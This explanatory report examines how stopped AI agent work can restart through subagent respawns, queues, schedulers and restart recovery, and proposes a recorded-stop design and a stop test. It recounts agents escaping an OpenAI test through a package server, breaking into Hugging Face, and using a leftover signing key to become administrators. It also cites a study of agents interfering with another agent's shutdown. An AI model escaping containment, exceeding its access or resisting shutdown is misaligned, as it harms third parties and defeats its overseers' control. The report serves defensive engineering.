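Even if the owner's stop reaches every part of the clean-up at four o'clock, the accounts may not be open in the morning, because several parts of an agent system are designed to start work again. A parent can replace a failed subagent, a queue can hand out an unfinished task a second time, a scheduler starts jobs at set times, and a harness can resume work that a restart interrupted.

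Most of these features are meant to help work survive failures, and a cancelled task can look just like a crashed one, with a record that the work began, no record that it finished, and no process doing it. In Think, Cloudflare's framework for chat agents, a watchdog aborts a model's reply if it stalls. According to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, Think treats this as "just another interruption" and schedules a continuation, as it does when the agent is removed from memory. That is the right response to a stall, because nobody wanted the reply to end, but a harness that handled the owner's stop the same way would restart the clean-up. Joshi lists a similar fault, in which a harness treats a stop as a failure because it arrived during the wait before a retry.

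### A parent that replaces its subagent

If the harness kills A1 and leaves A running, A's model receives an error instead of A1's results. A still has its instructions to get the accounts closed, so it could reasonably start another subagent, A2, on the rest of the list.

kumaakh (2026), in *Background agents*, a ticket for the agent tool apra-fleet, describes how this could happen. A background agent misbehaves by sending the same prompt to another agent several times. The coordinator kills the sessions doing the work, but it can't cancel the background agent, which is still waiting for replies. When its calls fail, it may send them again. This is one user's report from April 2026, and it describes the retry as a risk, with no count of how often it happened.

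The ticket and its follow-up list several possible fixes. One is a stop signal that lets the agent finish its current tool call but not start new ones, which would work for A. Another is for the fleet's server to check, before each start, whether an earlier task is still running for the same agent, and kill it if so. That prevents two copies of A1 from running at once, but it doesn't help after a stop, because the earlier copy is no longer running and the server would accept the new one. A third is to limit the agent's turns and tell it in its prompt to give up after a set number of retries. With a limit of three, A could still start three replacements.

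If the harness stops the tree from the bottom up, each parent is still running when its child is stopped and may replace it. If it works from the top down, it can lose track of A1 when A ends, unless it keeps its own list of the tree. In either order, A might start A2 just after the harness has listed A's children. The harness would then end A and A1 and leave A2 running as an orphan.

The harness should first block new starts anywhere in the tree. It can then safely stop work from the bottom up, which gives A time to collect A1's final count.

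### A queue that delivers the task again

Many queues delete a task only when its worker confirms that it has finished. If no confirmation arrives in time, the queue gives the task to another worker. This protects against crashes, but it also restarts the task when someone deliberately kills its worker.

Suppose A1's steps come from such a queue, with a 60-second limit. The harness kills the worker 10 seconds into a step, after it has closed 5 accounts. Fifty seconds later, the queue gives the same step to a free worker, which closes the other 15. An idempotency key would keep the first 5 from being closed twice, but it wouldn't prevent the other 15 closures, because they are new.

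Messages about finished work can also restart a stopped agent. In Cloudflare's agent kit, a developer can have a finished background run post a message into the chat so that the model reacts to it. If the export survived the stop and finished at five o'clock, that message would start the assistant again, with the clean-up still in its conversation. To guard against this, a stop in OpenClaw also cancels the follow-up turns waiting to process subagents' results. It retires the batch of results behind those turns too, so that a delivery retry can't start the same turn under a new identifier. The user can still read the results.

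### The 02:00 check

The scheduled check can run again without a failure to trigger it, and turning the machine off overnight may only delay it. Some schedulers *catch up* by running jobs that came due while the scheduler was off. OpenClaw leaves its scheduled jobs to the scheduler's catch-up rules after a restart, so the check could run when the owner opens the laptop at nine.

Resuming a session can also restore its schedules. Li and colleagues created a lasting scheduled task in Claude Code, resumed the session in headless mode (without the interactive screen), and found the task still there. It didn't fire within the 200 seconds they waited, but one short test in one mode can't show that such a task never fires. The session's permission mode did not carry over, so a restored schedule could run under different rules from those in force when the user approved it. Li and colleagues recommend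 asking the user again about restored schedules when a session resumes.

### A restart that resumes interrupted work

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, restarts for updates as well as after crashes. According to a comment in OpenClaw's code from version 2026.5.7, after a restart the Gateway looked for subagents whose runs were still marked active in the subagent registry and whose sessions carried the flag `abortedLastRun`. It cleared the flag and sent each one a message to resume its work. The flag's name shows that something cut the run short, but not whether that was a restart or a person. If a deliberate stop set the flag but failed to close A1's registry entry, A1 would have met both conditions.

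By September 2026, OpenClaw also checked a subagent run's age before resuming it, using the two-hour limit after which it stops counting a subagent as active. If A1 started at 4:00 and the Gateway restarted at 4:30, A1 would resume from its own conversation without a new prompt. If the Gateway restarted at 6:30, OpenClaw would close the run's record instead. After a crash that left no flag, OpenClaw resumed a run only if the session also recorded it as the exact run in progress when the Gateway died and no newer work had replaced it.

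A resumed run took over the original task's record. If the Gateway couldn't save that change, it kept trying until it succeeded, someone cancelled the task, a newer run replaced it, or the Gateway restarted again. A later edition, from October, has a more general rule that an explicit stop or cancellation is final and automatic recovery doesn't reopen it.

OpenClaw also had to handle subagents that failed each time they resumed. When a subagent went through recovery repeatedly within a short period, OpenClaw saved a *tombstone*, a marker that kept later restarts from resuming it. A tombstone ends a crash loop, but it would be a poor substitute for a stop, because A1 would already have resumed several times before OpenClaw saved one.

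The newest edition of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes a design that replaces the one used up to version 2026.10.9:

| | September 2026 | Newest design |
|---|---|---|
| What resumes | Each interrupted subagent, in its own session | The top-level session only; its running subagents end |
| Age limit | Two hours, or the run's time limit plus a grace period | None; the run must belong to a shutdown or crash that still awaits recovery |
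| Limit on repeats | A tombstone after repeated recoveries | Recovery resumes each recorded run once |

After a restart, the top-level agent gets one message with an instruction to inspect the current state and continue. This is safer than resuming A1 directly, because the assistant can check how many accounts have closed. But if the owner had stopped only A, by name, and the assistant was busy with something else when the Gateway restarted, the assistant's conversation would contain both an unfinished clean-up and an instruction to continue. Its model might then start the clean-up again.

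Shutting the Gateway down doesn't stop the work for good either. A normal shutdown saves a marker for each working session, and the next start resumes those sessions. An owner who shut everything down to stop the clean-up would find it running again after the restart. OpenClaw lets the program that manages the Gateway prevent this by setting a token. The Gateway records the token with all the work it starts, and after a restart it resumes only work with the same token. The managing program can therefore stop work for good by starting the next Gateway with a different token, and messages still in the queue then end without running. Without a token, every normal restart resumes the work.

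Joshi describes the opposite problem, in which a crash marker survives a deliberate stop and a restart continues work the person had ended. This could happen if a harness sets the marker when a turn begins and clears it only when the turn finishes normally. The evidence for this is weak. Joshi tags both this fault and the rule that a restart must never continue a stopped turn as "Believed", which covers faults inferred by reasoning, seen once or seen in other harnesses.

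### Recording the stop first

All four routes can use the same remedy. The harness saves the stop before acting on it, and everything that can start work has to check that record:

```
stop(job):
    save to disk: raise the job's version number, stop begun
    end the job's agents and commands
    delete its queued tasks and waiting messages
    suspend its schedules
    clear any marker that would resume it after a restart
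    save to disk: stop carried out

start(task, job, version):     # for parents, queues, schedulers and recovery
    in one transaction:
        if version is older than the job's current version: refuse
        add the task to the list of running work
    launch the task

after_restart():
    carry out every stop that has begun but not ended
    then resume other interrupted work
```

Saving the new version number also prevents new starts. If A tries to start A2 afterwards, the harness refuses. If A2 was added to the list just before, the harness finds it there and ends it, first waiting for the launch to finish if necessary.

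The record of a stop shouldn't be kept only in the agent's conversation. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running without permission checks. All three agents they tested also loaded a forged entry as a user's message when a session resumed. A faulty agent could delete a stop recorded in its transcript or add an instruction to carry on.

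In the shop, the record changes what happens on each route:

| Event after the stop | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| A's model learns that A1 failed | A starts A2 on the rest of the list | The harness refuses to start A2 |
| The queue hands out A1's step again | Another worker closes 15 accounts | The worker's start fails |
| The clock reaches 02:00 | Newly inactive accounts close | The check is suspended, or refused if the harness missed its entry |
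| The Gateway restarts | The assistant or A1 continues the clean-up | Recovery skips it |

A restart midway through the stop is harder to handle. The owner says "stop" 10 seconds into A1's step, and the harness saves the record and ends the assistant. Two seconds later, with 6 accounts closed, the harness crashes. A, A1 and B end with the harness, but A1's account-closing command is a separate process and keeps running. The harness is running again 18 seconds later. It finds the unfinished stop, leaves the agents ended, kills the command and suspends the 02:00 check. By then the command has closed 9 more accounts, unless the database was also refusing the old version number.

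If the harness had cancelled A, A1 and B before saving the record of the stop, it would have found no sign of a stop when it restarted and might have resumed them. A crash before the record is saved still loses the stop, so the harness shouldn't display "stopping" until the record is on disk. An owner who never sees "stopping" should say "stop" again.

A stop recorded this way lasts until the owner lifts it. If the owner says "carry on" the next morning, the harness gives a new version number to the work it starts then, but a task left in the queue from the day before is still out of date. The agents must not be able to raise the number or fetch a new one.

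The procedure covers only starts that check the record. An outside scheduler won't check it, so the job it launches should do so as its first step.

### Schedules the owner still wants

The owner may have stopped the clean-up because it was slowing the shop's website on a busy afternoon, and may be happy for the check to run at 02:00. The assistant may also have set up an unrelated weekly sales email a month earlier. So deleting every schedule the assistant ever made would be a bad response to a one-word message.

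Under structured concurrency, a schedule is a sleeping task that ends when its scope ends. A forgotten check therefore can't run later, but the sales email is also cancelled unless someone placed it in a longer-lived scope beforehand. Stopping jobs by name leaves all other jobs scheduled, so the email is still sent, but the check also runs unless the owner remembers to stop it.

If a stop removes permission, the check can still start at 02:00 but can't close anything. The email needs its own permission, or it will fail along with the clean-up.

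An agent that receives the stop as a message can work out from its conversation which schedule belongs to which job, and ask the owner about the check. It has to do this at the time of the stop, because a job scheduled for 02:00 may start a fresh agent without the earlier conversation, which contains the instruction to stop.

The harness can suspend the schedules that the stopped job created, leave the others running, and show the owner both lists. Suspending the check by mistake delays it by one night unless the owner restores it before 02:00, whereas leaving it running by mistake closes customers' accounts while the owner is asleep. A schedule that only sends a report is better left running, and the harness can ask the owner about it later.

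## How to tell that everything has stopped

Suppose the harness has recorded the owner's stop, ended every agent it could find and suspended the 02:00 check. It now has to report a status to the owner. "Stopped" would cover A, A1, B, the export script, the scheduler and a payment company, and the harness can't observe all of them equally well.

### What an acknowledgement proves

An acknowledgement proves only that a program received the stop request. Nous Research therefore lists `CANCEL_REQUESTED` and `CANCELLED` separately among the nine states of a Hermes subagent. Hermes never changes a final result, but it keeps the result in memory for only an hour. If Hermes restarts, a plugin that queries subagent A1 gets `RECONNECT_UNAVAILABLE` instead of a result. A1 ended with the old process, but a command that it launched separately may still be running.

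When the count that follows a `/stop` includes failures, as in "stopped 2, failed 1", OpenClaw advises users to inspect the remaining tasks and cancel them again. It also warns that cleanup may continue after it acknowledges the stop. But the count covers only the subagents on OpenClaw's list, so if subagent A1 was missing from it, "stopped 2, failed 0" would look like a complete success.

A display can also show subagents as active after they have finished. In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes a panel that showed three subagents as "Starting up" about two hours after they had finished. Clicking "Stop All" changed nothing. The user checked the subagents' transcripts on disk, which showed that all three had finished successfully. Another user had ten stuck entries in July 2026 and could clear them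 reliably only by opening a new chat.

These are a few users' accounts of a display that didn't match the work, and they don't show that any agent ignored a stop. The opposite fault, which Li and colleagues found in Claude Code's stop tool, is more dangerous because the user believes that running work has ended. Still, people learn to ignore a panel that is often wrong, and may then miss an agent that really is running. The transcripts don't fully prove that everything has stopped, since they show that each subagent's loop ended but not that every command it launched did.

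In the shop, each kind of evidence answers a different question:

| What the harness observes | What this proves | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A1 acknowledges the cancellation | The request arrived | A1 may close more accounts |
| A1's loop has ended | A1 will request no more tools | Its last command may still be closing accounts |
| A1's control group is empty | No process in that group is running | A container started through Docker may continue |
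| The database has the new version number | Requests with the old number can't close accounts | The export may continue |
| The payment company reports the refund as paid | The customer has the money | Nothing more on this refund |

The harness should report each part separately, for example "Clean-up stopped, 6 accounts closed. Export ended. Refund: no answer yet." If A1's machine is unreachable, the harness can't determine whether A1 has ended. But if the database enforces a 60-second lease, the harness can report after a minute that A1 can't close any more accounts, which is what the owner most needs to know.

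### Checking agents one at a time

A harness that checks agents one at a time can wrongly conclude that everything has stopped, even if each check is accurate. Suppose it checks B at 16:01:00 and finds it idle. One second later, A sends B the final figures and ends. At 16:01:02, the harness checks A and finds that it has ended. Each result was correct at the time of the check, but B is now writing a report.

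Blocking new starts and messages before the check prevents this. If the harness can't block messages, it can count the messages the agents have sent and received, and repeat the check. It can conclude that the agents have finished if they are all idle and two checks in a row give the same totals, with as many messages received as sent. This method works only for agents that need a message to start working, so it wouldn't catch the 02:00 check.

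### A test of the whole stop

Joshi tests stops with a *scripted provider*, a program that stands in for the model and sends prepared replies. It can hold a reply open for as long as the tester likes, so the stop reliably arrives in the chosen phase. Joshi lists six phases:

- before the harness sends a request to the model
- while the reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook (a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as the end of a session)
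- while a tool is running
- while the harness is waiting to retry

After each stop, Joshi's test checks that no new tool or model request has started and no child process is still alive. It also checks the text the model will read, the program's exit code and whether the closing hooks ran.

Delegated work needs a wider test, because some of its effects appear on other systems. The shop could use a copy of its database and a stand-in for the payment company, and build this tree before each run:

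- A and A1, with A1 closing test accounts 20 at a time
- a background script that adds a line to a file every second
- a refund waiting for the tester's approval
- another refund already sent to the stand-in, which waits 20 seconds before paying
- a scheduled check due two minutes after the stop

```
for each phase:
    repeat 30 times:
        build the tree and run it until the phase begins
        send "stop"
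        wait for "stopped", or fail after a time limit
        record the state of the database and the payment stand-in
        wait 3 minutes
        record both again
        fail if any tool or model request started after the stop
        fail if any process from the tree is still alive
        fail if an old approval or credential still works
        fail if anything changed that the harness had not listed as possible
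```

To check for open permissions, the tester clicks "Allow" on the old approval request, then repeats one of A1's earlier requests with its old credential and version number. Both must fail. The last line of the test allows for the refund already sent, which the stand-in may pay after the stop. That is acceptable if the harness reported the refund's outcome as unknown, but the test fails if another account closes.

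The three-minute wait has to be longer than the longest delay before work can resume. In the shop, a step lasts 40 seconds, a queue may hand out a task again after 60 seconds, and the scheduled check is due after 120 seconds. A tester who looked after ten seconds could see no activity and miss all three.

Some faults depend on which of two events happens a few milliseconds earlier. To catch them, Joshi repeats the open-approval and slow-hook phases thirty times. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 96% chance of showing up at least once in thirty runs, compared with 41% in five. For a fault that appears in one run out of a hundred, the chance in thirty runs is only 26%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 runs. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. With thirty runs in each of the six phases, the shop's test would need about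 nine hours of waiting, so it could run overnight.

Joshi also scored the harness against a checklist of 30 items. It met 11 and failed 14, including the one on stopping. Joshi didn't test the other five. Joshi built the harness and was the only rater, and the results cover only one program, but they show that someone who knows exactly what a stop should do can still fail to build one.

A scripted provider tests the harness but doesn't show how a model would respond. If the stop depends on A's model sending A1 an instruction to end, the shop also has to test the real model with many wordings of "stop".

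### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop agents that had escaped from a test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn security flaws into working attacks. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents that should have been isolated found a way out through Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's report gives these steps in its response:

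| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Monitoring raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt server, and agents reach the internet again |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
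| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new ExploitGym runs and cuts the research agents' network access |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of research models has ended |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another model from the family still in use, and shuts it down |

Five and a half hours passed between the second alert and the first stops. In that time, agents gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

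Ending the runs wasn't enough. In the first hours of 20 July, staff also ended six groups of containers that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages. None of these would have appeared in a list of running agents.

Old credentials were another problem. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators. In the shop, A1 could similarly leave a password in a file for a later agent to find, so the stop test has to try old credentials.

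OpenAI's account of its initial response doesn't explain how staff confirmed the shutdown they reported on 23 July, or how they found the model they had missed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July, before OpenAI began stopping the runs, so it doesn't answer these questions either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, though Fortune gives the starting date as 7 July.

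OpenAI now plans a tool that can find and halt test runs across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if staff don't respond to an alert within a short time.

### Who may stop what

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run but decided not to. Perez argues that this is the usual problem. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Perez analysed 1,213 AI incidents and judged that about 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, people lacked the legal authority to stop the AI, not the technical means. The figures depend on how Perez classified each incident, but they're a reason to decide in advance who may stop an agent.

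A parent should be able to stop the subagents it started and their descendants, but no others. Hermes enforces this limit with handles, so a plugin with a forged handle can't cancel anything. The principal should be able to stop all work done on their behalf, whichever agent started it. OpenClaw doesn't always allow this. When a program sends `sessions.abort` with the identifier of a run that OpenClaw has recovered, OpenClaw cancels the run's children only if the parent accepts the stop. If the parent is already finishing, the children keep running.

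The operator runs the harness, so it can stop everything on its machines, including work for other customers. The company that serves the model can halt every loop that uses it by refusing requests. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of whether the software vendor or the head of IT at the company using the software should make the decision.

When these parties disagree, a stop from anyone entitled to give one should take effect, and only that party or one with more authority should be able to lift it. If A wants A1 to continue but the owner has stopped it, A1 ends. If A stops A1 by mistake, the owner can restart it and loses only a few minutes. This rule lets an impostor halt the shop's work, so the harness has to verify who sent the stop. Joshi suggests sending the stop as a structured request that names the sender, and having subagents report who stopped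 them, so that A can tell the owner's stop from a crash.

The rule works only within one organisation, because no organisation can halt agents that another runs. Dubach dates Hugging Face's decision to cut off the agents to 13 July, six days before OpenAI began stopping their runs. Cutting them off protected Hugging Face, but agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The two companies didn't realise they were probably investigating the same incident until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

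Organisations whose agents work together could agree in advance whom to contact, how soon the other side must act and what evidence it must send back. Without such an agreement, an organisation can still refuse access to its own systems.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass a *stand-down drill*. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. It has to test the agents as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they can do together.

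The argument for a team drill is based on the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident is good evidence that agents can combine in ways their developers didn't expect, but weaker evidence that they would ignore a stop, because nobody tried to stop them during the attack. The best support for a team drill is that OpenAI had to clean up shared message areas afterwards, which no test of a single agent would have found.

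An experiment also supports testing agents in teams. According to Financial Express, Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models to see whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled tests don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for broadband network operators. An employee asks an agent to make several harmless simulated changes, with a message to a supplier pending and an account update queued. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. The company then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the delegated tasks ended. Tsipursky suggests that an outside evaluator could check this, even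 when the service provider reports no problems.

A drill should also have a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that people must be able to interrupt an AI system within the time the task requires. If the shop can tolerate at most five wrongly closed accounts, A1 has to stop within 10 seconds, so a drill that takes two minutes to stop everything has failed.

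Passing a stop test once isn't enough, because a new tool or a changed setting can later open a gap. OpenAI likewise recommends testing security controls in general continuously.

### What the law would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop *inference* (running a model to produce output), cut off users and shut the system down. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The shop would therefore have no duty under the bill, but the company behind its model might.

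Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then verify this through an audit, system data or an inspection. Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill doesn't mention subagents or copies of a model. Stopping inference would halt A, A1 and B if they all used the company's service, but it wouldn't stop a command that A1 had already started. Its definition of an AI system includes software that "operates autonomously" by using AI, so a regulator might apply it to a harness and its subagents. It's less clear what a company would have to do about copies running on other people's machines.

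Emergency orders would cover only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the emergency power didn't apply, even though the damage happened outside the test environment.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes two other House bills from September, one on standards for controlling agents and one on an emergency button. The Senate blocked an attempt to speed through a separate emergency-button bill. On 18 September, California's governor ordered work on emergency shutdowns for the most advanced models. The order asks for recommendations, so it does not specify how far a shutdown would have to reach. It also says that independent experts should continually verify that the mechanisms work.

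Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, as well as end the agents' own processes, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies recommend planting decoys that reveal agents outside their permitted area, which could expose a copy missing from every list. They also advise companies to check that their shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. For the shop, that would mean repeating the stop test before the owner lets the clean-up resume.
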